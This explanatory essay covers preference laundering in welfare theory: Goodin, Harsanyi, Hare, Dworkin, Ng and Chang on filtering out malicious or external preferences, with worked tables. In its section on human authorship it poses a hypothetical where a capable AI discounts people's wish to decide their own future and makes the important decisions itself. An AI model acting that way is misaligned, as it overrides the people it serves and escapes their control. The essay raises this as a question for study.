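# Filtering out biased or malicious preferences, and whether an AI could discount humanity's wish to author its own future

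## What does it mean to launder a preference?

Preference laundering means removing, correcting or giving less weight to some of people's preferences before or while combining everyone's preferences into a judgement about what would be best for society. The idea belongs to welfare theory, the part of economics and moral philosophy that studies how well off people are and how to rank states of society by the well-being in them. Many welfare theorists hold that people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. This view is simple and lets people decide for themselves what a good life is, but it has trouble with preferences that are cruel or based on a mistake. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (1995) named one remedy in *Laundering preferences*, which proposes that theorists try washing preferences that seem dirty before they give up on preferences altogether.

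### Getting what one wants

Utilitarians, who judge acts and policies by the well-being that results, at first measured well-being by happiness. For Jeremy Bentham, the best-known early utilitarian, a life went well in so far as pleasure outweighed pain. Economists moved away from that measure largely for practical reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains, pleasures and pains are inside people's heads and hard to measure, especially when comparing one person's with another's. People's choices, however, reveal their preferences, and economists could rank those and put a money value on satisfying them. According to Heathwood (2014), *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the economist A. C. Pigou still located welfare in states of consciousness in 1920 and treated desire as an indirect gauge of them, but later welfare economists took the satisfaction of preferences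 to be welfare itself.

Happiness and preference satisfaction usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its users any experience they like, such as that of writing a great novel, without their knowing that it is an illusion. If welfare is a matter of how life feels, it is hard to say what the user loses. On the preference view, the user loses something because they wanted to write a novel and did not write one. As Heathwood states the standard theory, a desire is fulfilled if the desired thing happens, whether or not the person feels fulfilled. People can therefore have a stake, in this technical sense, in events far outside their own experience, including how strangers live and what the world is like in a century. The philosopher L. W. Sumner thought this went too far, because he could not see how an event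 too distant to affect a person could make that person's life go better.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the preference view its best-known moral defence in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977). Under his principle of preference autonomy, a person's own wants are the final test of what is good or bad for that person. Anyone who proposes to launder preferences has to reconcile the proposal with this principle or give the principle up, and Harsanyi wanted to keep it.

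### Adding preferences up

To get from what each person wants to what is best for everyone, a theorist needs a rule of aggregation, which combines many people's preferences into one ranking of outcomes. The usual first step is to represent each person's preferences by a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. The numbers also have to reflect how strongly people want things, which economists infer from the risks people will take. Harsanyi gives the case of a man who pays $5 for one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000. If he is choosing sensibly, winning must matter to him at least a thousand times as much as losing his $5, even though the prize is only 200 times the stake.

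The rule that most concerns the debate about laundering is a weighted sum:

W = a1U1 + a2U2 + ... + anUn

Here W is the social utility of an outcome, U1 to Un are the utilities that the n members of society get from it, and a1 to an are positive weights that set how much each member counts. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) adds a constant, which doesn't change how outcomes rank. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that social preferences must take this form if three conditions hold. Each individual's preferences must be consistent in the way that decision theory requires, social preferences must be consistent in the same way, and the Pareto principle must hold, under which A is socially better than B if someone prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A. The result is remarkable because none of these conditions involves adding anything up. If society must also treat everyone alike,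 the weights are equal and W ranks outcomes by the plain sum of utilities.

Adding up people's welfare makes sense only if one person's units are comparable with another's. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory (the mathematical study of collective decisions), held that such comparisons have no meaning. Harsanyi replied that people make them all the time, as when a family with one nut left at the end of a trip decides who needs it most. They do it by imagining themselves in the other person's place, with the other person's tastes and upbringing. Welfare can also be combined without adding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a rule called maximin, which ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. But changing the rule would not remove the problem of malicious preferences. If welfare is preference satisfaction and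 the worst-off person is a frustrated sadist, maximin gives priority to relieving his frustration.

### The sadist and the starving person

Goodin opens by contrasting a starving person who eats a meal with a sadist who enjoys watching somebody suffer. Each might add, say, ten units to the social sum, and Goodin objects that a theory based on utilities alone gives no way to distinguish the two gains.

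The sum also includes the victim's loss, but this protects the victim only when that loss is larger than the sadists' total gain. If the victim loses a hundred units and one sadist gains ten, the theory correctly condemns the cruelty without filtering any preferences. If eleven sadists gain ten units each, it approves. Vicious preferences may be too rare for that to happen often, but *Laundering preferences* rejects this defence because it makes the victim's protection depend on how many people happen to have such preferences. Even when the single sadist's ten units are outweighed, they still count as a reason in favour of the cruelty, and most people would say they are no reason at all.

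Many liberal thinkers have answered with rights, which protect people regardless of what others want. Goodin thinks they give up on preferences too early. In his view, the trouble starts with reducing a preference to a ranking of outcomes, which leaves out why people want what they want, what else they want and how their wants fit together. All of that is still information about people's preferences, and it might supply reasons for treating a meal and a torment differently.

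### Filters on what goes in and on what comes out

These two answers restrict a decision procedure at different points. An output filter, such as a right against torture, removes certain outcomes from consideration, however strongly people prefer them. An input filter, such as a rule that the enjoyment of torture counts for nothing, leaves certain preferences out when utilities are added up.

For example, two parents are deciding whether to take their three children to the swimming pool or the funfair, and they score how much each child would like each outing. Ana is afraid of the rides. Ben likes the rides a little, but he likes the funfair mostly because he enjoys seeing Ana frightened.

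| | Pool | Funfair |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 0 |
| Ben, for the outing itself | 2 | 3 |
| Ben, for Ana's fright | 0 | 5 |
| Cem | 4 | 6 |
| Sum | 13 | 14 |

The funfair wins on the plain sum. If the parents exclude Ben's spiteful preference, giving it zero weight, the funfair drops to 9 and the family goes swimming. If they discount it, they give it some weight, but less than its strength would earn. At half weight the funfair scores 11.5 and still loses; at nine-tenths it scores 13.5 and wins. A discounted preference can therefore still decide the matter if it is strong enough or if enough people share it, while an excluded one never can. Either way, the parents adjust one of Ben's preferences but not his standing, so in the formula his U changes and his a stays the same. *Laundering preferences* makes the same point about society at large, that everyone's preferences count, but not necessarily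 all of each person's preferences.

With an output filter, the parents would adopt a rule that no outing may frighten a child, and the funfair would be out even if it scored 40. This protects Ana more securely than any input filter does, because under an input filter two more children who honestly loved the rides could still make the funfair win. But Goodin points to two drawbacks that the input filter avoids. The rule disregards Cem's liking for the rides, which has nothing wrong with it. It also still counts Ben's spite when the family chooses among the remaining options, so if the choice is between the pool and the park, Ben can back the park simply because Ana finds it dull. Goodin also prefers input filters because people can be insulted by how others reach a decision as well as by the decision itself. Parents who count Ben's glee in the funfair's favour have already slighted Ana, even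 if the family ends up at the pool.

Goodin admits that few institutions work by input filters, but the idea is old. Rousseau wanted people's "particular wills" left out of the general will. Some economists have proposed the reverse, giving certain goods more weight than people's preferences for them justify.

Laundering can also correct a preference instead of removing it or giving it less weight. Heathwood describes a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has become severely allergic to cherries. A host who knows about the allergy will reasonably act on what the man would want if he knew too. Heathwood adds that a theorist may not need this correction. Eating the pie would frustrate many of the man's other desires, such as not to be sick and to go on a hike, so a tally of all his uncorrected desires already comes out against it. Some preferences that seem to need a filter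 are already outweighed by others, often the same person's, and filtering them only adds a risk of error.

Filtering can conflict with the Pareto principle when that principle is applied to raw preferences. Suppose a man wants his dead rival's grave to fall into neglect, out of spite, and nobody else alive cares either way. By the Pareto principle, neglect is socially better, but a filter that excludes spite makes the two outcomes equal. Anyone who filters therefore has to apply the Pareto principle only to the preferences that remain, and Harsanyi's theorem then gives a weighted sum of laundered utilities instead of raw ones. However, *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* shows that when a Pareto principle fails only slightly, the social ranking stays close to a weighted sum, which suggests that a filter on a few rare preferences would leave most social judgements unchanged.

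### What could justify a filter

Ben's parents need a reason beyond their own disapproval to discard his glee and keep Cem's enthusiasm. The reasons proposed in the literature concern what a preference is about, how it arose, or what its holder would say about it.

The most familiar objections concern what a preference is about. Harsanyi excluded preferences such as sadism and malice from his social sum, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting people's preferences about the goods and opportunities that others get. Other objections concern how a preference arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained for the monastery since early childhood and now turns down work as a cook or a gardener outside it. There is nothing wrong with wanting to be a monk, but his preference is doubtful because he has no conception of the alternatives. A third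 kind of objection appeals to what the holder would say about the preference. A clear example is an addict who craves a drug and wishes that he did not. Goodin bases most of his argument on grounds like this last one, which come from a person's own preferences.

These three grounds can conflict. A bigot may have thought his bigotry through and stand by it, in which case we can still object to its content but can't appeal to his own considered view. Some strange preferences are hard to fault on any of these grounds. The political philosopher John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician, fully informed about her options, who wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Heathwood doubts that full information must put an end to such desires, and suspects that people who say it would are quietly assuming that ideal reflection removes desires for things not worth having. That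 assumption brings in a standard of worth that doesn't depend on desire, so it abandons the preference view while seeming to refine it. Every proposal to launder preferences raises a similar suspicion, that the launderer may be relying on their own values.

### The wish for human authorship

Some people also have a preference about the whole course of history. They want humanity to decide and make its own future, even if an artificial intelligence could bring about one as good or better. This wish for human authorship differs from the fear that a machine would do the job badly. Heathwood distinguishes wanting a thing as a means from wanting it for its own sake, and gives the example of someone who wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. Once she cancels the trip, she gains nothing from the snow. Similarly, a person who wants humans in charge only because machines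 make mistakes will lose interest if the machines stop making them, whereas someone who wishes for human authorship will still want humans to decide. The wish also resembles the desires that Nozick's experience machine leaves unsatisfied, because an illusion of having decided would not fulfil it.

Preference-based theories have some room for valuing the act of choosing. Harsanyi proposed that free personal choice among activities has a "procedural utility" V, in addition to the utility W of whatever results. A person may then choose an option with a worse outcome, as long as the shortfall is no greater than V. He was thinking of someone who wants to read a novel without first proving that there is no better way to spend the evening. That is very different from a species wanting to run its own affairs, but both the reader and the species would be accepting a somewhat worse result for the sake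 of having chosen it.

The wish becomes a practical problem if an AI system is to act on everyone's combined preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes acting on combined preferences as the traditional answer to whom an AI should serve when people disagree, and notes that defenders of this answer often appeal to Harsanyi's theorem. Developers already combine preferences roughly when they train language models on human ratings. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a single scoring function to the results. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under idealised conditions, this function ranks an answer by how often a randomly chosen rater would prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. The comparisons record which answer people preferred but not why, which is the thin kind of information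 that Goodin complained of.

Suppose a far more capable system chooses between two futures. In one, it makes the important decisions and people are somewhat healthier and richer. In the other, people make the decisions, and some of them choose badly. If the system counts the wish for human authorship at full strength, the second future may well have the higher sum. But the system might conclude that the wish comes from pride, or from a bias in favour of one's own kind, and filter it out as Ben's parents filter out his spite. The sum would then favour the first future. Would the system have legitimately corrected human preferences, or overridden them?

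## Which preferences have been excluded because of what they are about?

Harsanyi wanted to exclude some preferences from social utility while still letting each person's own wants determine what is good for that person. He first replaced the preferences people show with those they would have if they were better informed and thinking clearly. He then excluded ill-willed preferences, even those that no amount of information would change. Only the second step filters preferences by what they are about, and it needs its own defence.

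### Harsanyi's two steps

Harsanyi thought it absurd to claim that we owe people as much help with their utterly unreasonable wants as with their reasonable ones. A hedonist, who equates well-being with pleasure, can call a want irrational if the thing wanted will not bring pleasure. A preference utilitarian has no such outside test, so Harsanyi compared a person's manifest preferences with his true ones. Manifest preferences are those his behaviour shows, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or a burst of emotion. True preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi included only true preferences when adding up social utility. On his view, when we say that a man wants something bad for him, we mean that at some deeper level his own preferences conflict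 with what he is now trying to get.

According to the legal scholar Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), Harsanyi also held that it is fair to correct someone's preferences if that person would approve once they understood that the preferences might rest on factual mistakes and how those mistakes were likely to harm them.

The economist Heath (1988), in *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, doubted that any of this avoids an outside standard, because someone must decide how much reflection is enough and which facts are relevant. An observer who imagines himself in Paul's place must first choose between the rash Paul and the reasonable one, and Heath thought the observer could choose only by his own idea of what is reasonable. Heath also asked whether Harsanyi's scheme would force people to sell their property when they turned down a good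 price, or to visit the dentist twice a year. The worry about standards is serious, and the approval test only partly meets it, since somebody still has to predict what Paul would approve of. But the forced sales don't follow, because Harsanyi was defining what society should aim at, which leaves open who may compel whom, and Paul's true preferences may well include making his own bargains.

A sadist may know exactly what his victim feels, reason without error and be perfectly calm, and his preference for cruelty is then a true preference in Harsanyi's sense. Harsanyi therefore also excluded all clearly antisocial preferences, naming sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that, for a utilitarian, our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige me to help him hurt someone else out of ill will. The sadist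 remains a member of the moral community but, as Harsanyi put it, "not with his whole personality", because his hostile preferences are excluded.

Excluding antisocial preferences does not contradict Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy. Chang quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who says that excluding the sadist's preference means denying that he has a claim on the rest of us to fulfil it, and that we can do this while admitting that fulfilling it would be good for him. The exclusion changes only what others owe him, whereas replacing someone's manifest preferences with their true ones changes the judgement of what is good for them.

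Whether the exclusion follows from the rest of Harsanyi's theory is less clear. Besides his proof from the Pareto principle, he argued for utilitarianism by considering a choice between two societies in which the chooser has an equal chance of ending up in any position. He thought a rational chooser would pick the society with the higher average utility. But one of those positions is the sadist's, and whoever lands in it will have the sadist's tastes. A chooser thinking only of his own prospects would therefore count the sadist's gains along with everyone else's. The philosopher Eric Rakowski similarly objected that utilitarianism abandons its motivating idea when it excludes preferences about other people's shares. Chang answers that this depends on what the motivating idea was. Rakowski is right if it was a self-interested choice made in ignorance of one's place, but if it was an observer's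 equal concern for everyone, the exclusion puts that idea into practice. Harsanyi appealed to both ideas, but only his appeal to goodwill justifies the exclusion.

Harsanyi knew that he had a list of four vices and no theory behind it. In a footnote he mentioned the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that morality requires us to respect only people's legitimate interests. Excluding malice would be a special case of that view, but Harsanyi conceded that Nelson had given no clear formal criterion of legitimacy. He wrote that a satisfactory theory would be a major step forward, and left it for another occasion. The lack of a criterion hardly matters for torture, but it matters for a worker who resents a colleague's higher pay for the same job, or a widow who wants her husband's killer to stay in prison. Resentment is on Harsanyi's list, and the widow's wish is hostile. Harsanyi may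 have used the word "clearly" to keep his exclusion from covering such cases, but people who agree with his principle could still disagree about both.

### Do bad preferences need excluding?

Some utilitarians think sadistic pleasures should not be excluded because of what they are about. J. J. C. Smart imagined a universe with a single conscious being who falsely believes that others exist and are in agony, and who delights in the thought. Smart considered this universe better than an empty one, since the being is happy and harms nobody. He thought we recoil from the example because the sadists we know about do harm. In the same way, someone who got an electric shock every time he tasted cheese as a child would find cheese disgusting, though there is nothing wrong with cheese. On this view, sadistic pleasure is bad only because of its consequences, which a utilitarian already counts.

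The philosopher R. M. Hare gave the fullest version of this reply. He argued that everyday moral principles must be simple enough to teach to children and to use under stress. A person with plenty of time and complete knowledge of the facts would reason case by case and add up everyone's desires, including wicked ones. That person would still want children to grow up believing that cruelty counts for nothing, because the total almost never justifies sadism in practice. The victim usually suffers more than the sadist enjoys, sadists can find other pleasures or even be cured, and letting them have their way has enormous side effects. Hare accepted his theory's implication that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were strong enough to outweigh all their suffering, the desire ought to be satisfied. But he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong, and he said that our intuitions,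 acquired for ordinary life, are no guide to such remote cases.

Harsanyi answered in 1988, in a passage that Chang cites, that the desire need not be extraordinary if enough people share it. Suppose that each persecutor gains 1 unit from driving out a minority and each victim loses 1,000. With N persecutors and n victims, persecution raises the social sum whenever

N × 1 > n × 1,000

that is, whenever there are more than 1,000 persecutors to each victim. A society might try to deal with this by discounting hateful preferences to a tenth of their strength. Each persecutor's gain then counts as 0.1, and the line moves to 10,000 to 1. With twenty victims, who lose 20,000 between them, the totals are as follows.

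| Persecutors | Persecutors per victim | Gain in full | Gain at one-tenth | Gain if excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

In a town of ten thousand, the victims are safe under any of the three rules. With a hundred thousand persecutors, they need at least the discount, and with a million, even the discount doesn't protect them. A hundredfold discount would only move the threshold to 100,000 persecutors per victim. Any fixed discount fails at some ratio, which is why Chang holds that a liberal theory must exclude such preferences outright. The fewer the victims, the fewer persecutors it takes to reach that ratio. The philosopher Bernard Williams had already argued that when a majority finds the mere presence of a minority disagreeable, the calculation is most likely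 to favour removing the minority if it is small.

Hare replied that the necessary ratio of persecutors to victims would verge on fantasy, and that in real cases we do better to push institutions towards abandoning harmful desires. Chang finds neither point convincing. A large enough ratio doesn't seem far-fetched when the victims are very few, given the ethnic hatreds that exist. And making the wrongness of genocide depend on whether bigots can be reformed is no better than making it depend on how many there are. Chang also notes that Hare showed only that our intuitions might mislead us about strange examples, not that they mislead us about these. Someone who thinks such a case over at leisure may still conclude that the persecutors' satisfaction is no reason at all for the persecution.

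Less dramatic examples are more persuasive. Suppose that the ordinary costs and benefits of a trade barrier or a limit on immigration roughly balance. If officials then add the satisfaction that xenophobes would take in the measure, prejudice decides the matter. American judges have used an input filter to keep prejudice from deciding cases. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she had married a man of another race. The Court said that private biases may be beyond the law's reach, but that the law could not give them effect.

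Excluding malicious preferences removes only what malice adds to the sum. Suppose each persecutor gains 1 unit of hateful satisfaction and another 0.1 from the chance to buy a victim's house cheaply. Harsanyi's filter excludes the first gain but keeps the second, which is ordinary self-interest. The sum then favors persecution again once persecutors outnumber victims by more than 10,000 to 1, the same threshold as under the tenfold discount. The filter stops hatred from justifying persecution, but protecting victims from greed requires something more, such as a right.

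### The clash with Harsanyi's own axiom

Harsanyi's proof that social preferences must take the form of a weighted sum depends on the Pareto principle, which he called a weak and hardly objectionable axiom. He stated it for personal preferences, the everyday ones that guide people's behaviour, and Chang observes that he included antisocial preferences among them. Under the axiom, one person's spite can therefore determine the social preference when everyone else is indifferent, as with the man who wanted his dead rival's grave to fall into neglect. Later in the same paper, Harsanyi gave such spite no weight, so the axiom and the exclusion are inconsistent as he stated them.

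Restricting the axiom to filtered preferences would avoid the problem, but the proof would lose much of its appeal. It was appealing because it derived something as contested as utilitarianism from premises that almost anyone would accept. Applying the restricted axiom requires first knowing which preferences are legitimate, and Harsanyi admits in his footnote that he had no criterion for that. The theorem still shows how to combine preferences, but only after someone has decided which ones to approve.

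The other solution is to keep the axiom for all preferences and relax the exclusion where nobody objects. Harsanyi's reason for excluding malice is compatible with this. He argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another, and if nobody minds about the grave, nobody is hurt. Chang develops this idea into a general rule, but applies it to a class of preferences defined by Ronald Dworkin, which is broader than Harsanyi's four vices.

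### Dworkin's external preferences

Dworkin called a person's preference for his own enjoyment of goods or opportunities personal, and a preference for the assignment of goods and opportunities to others external. His example is a state law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant may have a personal preference for the policy because it improves his own chances of getting in, an external preference for it because he has contempt for black people and dislikes seeing the races mix, or both.

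Some invented figures show what is at stake. Suppose that ten black applicants lose 50 units each from the policy and a hundred white applicants gain 4 each from the reduced competition. The personal preferences come to 400 in favour and 500 against, and the policy fails. Now add a thousand white residents who will never apply to law school but who each gain 0.2 from knowing that it is segregated. That makes 600 in favour, and the policy passes. Dworkin objected that in such a case the black applicants lose because of how little other people think of them, and that a society which lets this happen denies them the equal concern it owes to everyone. (If the white applicants had gained 6 each, the policy would have passed on personal preferences alone. Dworkin's filter, like Harsanyi's, doesn't stop the self-interest of a large group.)

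The preferences Dworkin excludes go well beyond ill will. They include the moral disapproval felt by people who want to ban contraception or pornography, and also partial kindness, as when a white man is glad that black people do well but takes more pleasure in the success of other whites. Harsanyi's 1977 paper had instead counted the extra weight that people give to their family and friends among the personal preferences that make up the sum.

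Dworkin's best-known argument for excluding external preferences was that counting them is a form of double counting. Each of the thousand residents has a say about his own share of goods, and if the sum also includes his views about other people's shares, he seems to get a second say. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving these views out is a form of undercounting. The residents do care about segregation, however regrettably, and a sum that ignores some of what they care about treats them as less than equal. Chang thinks Hart's reply shows that Dworkin's argument is circular. In the figures above, each resident's 0.2 enters the sum only once, so it looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that a person's say should stop at his own share. Dworkin later explained that he had meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument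 itself.

A stronger argument concerns the content of certain external preferences. A Nazi wants Aryans to have more of their preferences fulfilled and Jews fewer, because of who they are. Utilitarians start from the claim that everyone's preferences count equally. Dworkin argued that the Nazi's preference is therefore a rival answer to the question utilitarians are trying to answer, so they have to regard it as wrong and can't treat it as one more taste to satisfy.

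Chang accepts part of this. He says a person can, without contradiction, believe that a theory is false, argue against it, and still count the disappointment of those who believe it. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell take a similar position when they reject principles of fairness but propose to count people's tastes for fairness like any other taste. The position is still awkward, because a utilitarian who holds it has to sacrifice some people's personal interests to views he considers baseless, just because those views are popular. Dworkin's argument is also too broad, since it would exclude preferences based on any theory of justice other than utilitarianism, including egalitarian theories such as that of John Rawls. It is too narrow as well, since it would miss a man who feels warmer towards his own race but isn't asserting a theory. Chang therefore bases the exclusion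 on a more general principle. Utilitarians add up preferences to show equal concern for everyone, and they defeat that purpose if they count preferences that have unequal concern built into them, whether from hatred, doctrine or favouritism.

Harsanyi eventually sided with Dworkin. By Chang's account, he wrote in 1988 that the nature of utilitarian ethics suggests excluding all external preferences, including altruistic ones. The economist Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, finds the same position in a 1995 paper of Harsanyi's. This brought Harsanyi closer to the formal criterion he had lacked, because it is easier to establish whether a preference concerns someone else's share than whether it is malicious. But the criterion excludes preferences that come from love as well as malicious ones, and it is unclear because, as Chang remarks, Dworkin never said what counts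 as a good. If having one's external preferences satisfied is itself a good, then every external preference is also a personal one. The distinction therefore needs a narrower definition of a good, perhaps one limited to the holder's own sensory or physical experience. But a narrower definition leaves more preferences outside the personal class, and someone has to decide how to classify those that concern neither one's own experience nor anybody else's share, perhaps including the wish for human authorship.

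### Counting concern for others

Ng uses an example of two people to defend disregarding kindness in some cases, which may seem a strange thing for a moral theory to do. The first person cares only about his own happiness. The second cares half as much about his happiness as about her own, so her preference score is her happiness plus half of his. Ng compares three states of their society.

| State | His happiness | Her happiness | Sum of happiness | Her preference score | Sum of preferences |
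|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| z | 8 | 5 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

If z is available, it has the highest total on either sum. If the choice is only between x and y, the sum of happiness favours x and the sum of preferences favours y. Ng argues that x is plainly better. If we ignore the names, x gives one person 7 and the other 2, while y gives one person 6 and the other 2, so any impartial rule that ranks more happiness above less will choose x. Counting preferences gives the wrong answer because his happiness counts once on his own account and again, at half weight, through her concern for him, while hers counts only once. Her concern also works against her, because it tips the sum towards y even though she prefers x by 8 to 5 with that concern included.

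Ng's table makes the charge of double counting much more precise than Dworkin did. Hart could say that each resident's wish entered the sum once, but in the table the man's happiness enters twice. Ng compares the case with laws against neglecting children. Those laws are meant to make a child's welfare count as much as the parents' does, and it would be a mistake to make it count for more because parents also care about their children.

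Ng doesn't want to exclude every feeling about other people. He says a person minds about others when their fortunes affect how happy she is, and has a concern for them when she would choose something for their sake even if it made her less happy. Economists had told him that concern without minding was impossible, since anyone who makes a sacrifice must get satisfaction from it. Ng answers with a story about an all-powerful Devil who orders you to press one of two buttons within two seconds. The first button sends you to a place of immense happiness and everyone else to hell. The second makes you slightly less happy and gives everyone else a pleasant life. Either way you lose your memory, so you will feel neither guilt nor pride. Ng thinks most people would press the second button, and they can't be doing it for their own happiness, because the first would make them happier.

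Ng would exclude people's concern for others from the social sum but include how they themselves feel about what happens to others. If two people drew lots to decide which of them had to die, and one was single with no close friends while the other had many relatives who loved her, most of us would hope, other things being equal, that the second survived, because her death would cause more suffering. Counting the relatives' grief does not count her life twice. Ng uses this point against Dworkin, whose filter seems to discard a mother's grief over her child's death as an external preference, although it may hurt her more than starvation would. Dworkin might reply that the death also reduces the mother's own opportunities. Ng answers that, unless opportunities are defined as welfare itself, there can be cases in which a person suffers greatly over what happens to others but loses no opportunity.

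This is a good objection to a filter that ignores suffering, but it gives victims no protection from people who enjoy persecuting them. Ng holds that feelings count, so the million persecutors could go back into the sum at full strength, provided that they really enjoyed the persecution and didn't merely want it. He does allow that there may be practical reasons, such as bad side effects, to disregard some external preferences that affect people's happiness, which comes close to Hare's defence and shares its weakness. His argument also leads him to abandon preferences and conclude, with the early utilitarians, that happiness is what ultimately matters. Someone who keeps to the preference view can still accept his arithmetic where a person's concern is for another's welfare, since the sum already includes that welfare. But the arithmetic doesn't extend to a preference for something that is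 nobody's welfare, such as the survival of a language that its last speakers are happy to give up, because a sum that leaves out that preference doesn't count it at all.

### Chang's repair

Chang keeps Dworkin's distinction but thinks Dworkin applied it too widely. Dworkin would not count an ascetic's preference for living simply so that others can have more, because it depends on a moral view about what others should have. But then a planner who maximised the sum would have a reason to get the ascetic to consume more, against his wishes, to correct the distortion his morals introduced. The same would be true of environmentalists who enjoy recycling because they believe in it. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of an opera singer who wouldn't perform for the fee alone but does so because she enjoys pleasing an audience. If that enjoyment doesn't count, she shouldn't be singing.

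Chang's remedy is to count people's preferences about their own lives, whatever moral or political beliefs lie behind them, and to exclude their preferences about how others live. Someone's wish not to encounter pornography on the street counts, even if the reasons are religious, but their wish that nobody look at it in private does not. Chang argues that equal concern for others limits what we may impose on them but leaves us free to run our own lives by our own convictions.

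The amended filter still conflicts with the Pareto principle, and not only when everyone except one spiteful man is indifferent. It can recommend an outcome that everybody likes less than some alternative. Chang shows this with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Two people, the Prude and the Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The Prude doesn't want to read it, but would hate even more for the Lewd to enjoy it. The Lewd would like to read it, but would get even more enjoyment from the Prude's discomfort at having to read it. The figures below are invented to fit Sen's story, and they show the external part of each preference separately.

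| Outcome | Prude: own reading | Prude: the Lewd's reading | Lewd: own reading | Lewd: the Prude's reading | Sum of all | Sum of personal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The Lewd reads it | 0 | −5 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| The Prude reads it | −2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | −2 |

If the filter counts only personal preferences, the Lewd should read the book, even though both he and the Prude would prefer that the Prude read it. The Prude rates reading it himself at −2 and the Lewd reading it at −5, while the Lewd rates the same two outcomes at 5 and 2.

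Sen used the story in 1970 to make a point about rights now known as the liberal paradox. Suppose each person has a right to decide what he reads. The Lewd wants to read the book, so it is better that he reads it than that nobody does. The Prude doesn't want to, so it is better that nobody reads it than that he does. But both would rather the Prude read it than the Lewd, so by the Pareto principle it is better that the Prude reads it than that the Lewd does. The ranking is circular, so no outcome is best. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle must sometimes give way, and that society may refuse an improvement that everyone wants if it rests on meddlesome preferences.

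Chang follows the philosopher Allan Gibbard in drawing the opposite conclusion. People can give up rights of this kind, so a liberal has no reason to stop the Prude and the Lewd from agreeing that the Prude will read the book and the Lewd won't. Sen objected that the personal right always yields in Gibbard's scheme. Chang answers that it yields only to an external preference of the same person, who has decided that this preference matters more to him, and never to a neighbour's disapproval. Sen also doubted that the bargain could be enforced, since the Lewd could hardly make sure that the Prude was really reading. Chang regards this as a practical difficulty that doesn't affect whether the bargain would be good if they could make it.

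From this he builds a general rule, which ranks outcomes by the filtered sum and gives everyone a claim to the best one. If everyone prefers another outcome, for whatever reasons, they can waive the claim, and that outcome then ranks higher. Otherwise the filtered ranking stands. To see how this limits malice, suppose the Prude and the Lewd must also divide a fixed sum of money from which each would benefit equally, and the Lewd would like the Prude to be poorer. If the Lewd's malice counted and were strong enough, the Lewd would get more of the money. Under Chang's rule they split it evenly and the Prude reads the book, because both prefer that the Prude read it instead of the Lewd, but the Prude would not agree to a smaller share. The victims of the million persecutors would not agree to their own expulsion either, so the Pareto principle does not apply and the hatred counts for nothing.

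Chang's reason for letting the filter lapse when everyone agrees is the one Harsanyi's wording suggested. Malice and contempt are bad reasons for making someone worse off, but no such reason is needed when nobody is made worse off. The rule also removes the conflict with Harsanyi's axiom, provided that Chang's procedure uses Harsanyi's stronger version of the Pareto principle, which it can. Chang works mainly with a weak version, which applies only when everyone prefers the change. Harsanyi's also applies when one person prefers it and nobody objects, as in the case of the neglected grave.

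A drawback of Chang's rule is that social rankings can jump. Kaplow and Shavell claimed to have proved that any measure of social welfare that depends on more than people's utility levels must sometimes favor making everyone worse off. Chang points out that their proof assumes continuity, meaning that a small enough change in an outcome makes only a small change in how well it ranks. His rule breaks this assumption. Suppose two outcomes give every person the same utility, but one is fairer and ranks higher. If everyone gets a penny more in the less fair outcome, it immediately ranks above the other, because everyone now prefers it. Kaplow and Shavell thought it odd that external preferences count when a reform leaves its least fortunate participant a penny better off but not when it leaves him a penny worse off. Chang replies that in the second case someone has to pay for another person's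 contempt, and that this is a difference in kind, however small the payment. His rule's rankings also depend on which outcomes are available, so adding a new option can change the order of two old ones.

The jumps will seldom matter in a large society, because unanimity is easy to break. By Chang's own reasoning, a single citizen who opposes an illiberal bargain on principle is enough to keep it from being a Pareto improvement. Among millions of people, someone will nearly always object on principle or stand to lose a penny, so in most public decisions his rule simply excludes external preferences. It then faces the difficulty that troubled Dworkin, because votes and prices reflect how much people want something without separating what they want for themselves from what they want for others. No government knows how to remove external preferences before counting them, so Dworkin proposed limiting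 the results instead. Majorities would vote on their mixed preferences, and individuals would have rights, such as free expression and free choice in sexual relations, wherever external preferences were likely to have decided the result.

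## Can people's own preferences justify ignoring some of them?

Harsanyi left malicious preferences out of the sum of social utility because goodwill can't oblige anyone to serve them. But a sadist who feels no goodwill may see no reason to accept the exclusion. Goodin wanted reasons that such a person would find harder to dismiss. In *Laundering preferences* he looks for grounds "internal to preferences themselves", so that an official who disregards one of a person's preferences can cite something else that person wants. If enough such grounds exist, a theorist can filter preferences without first deciding whose values are right.

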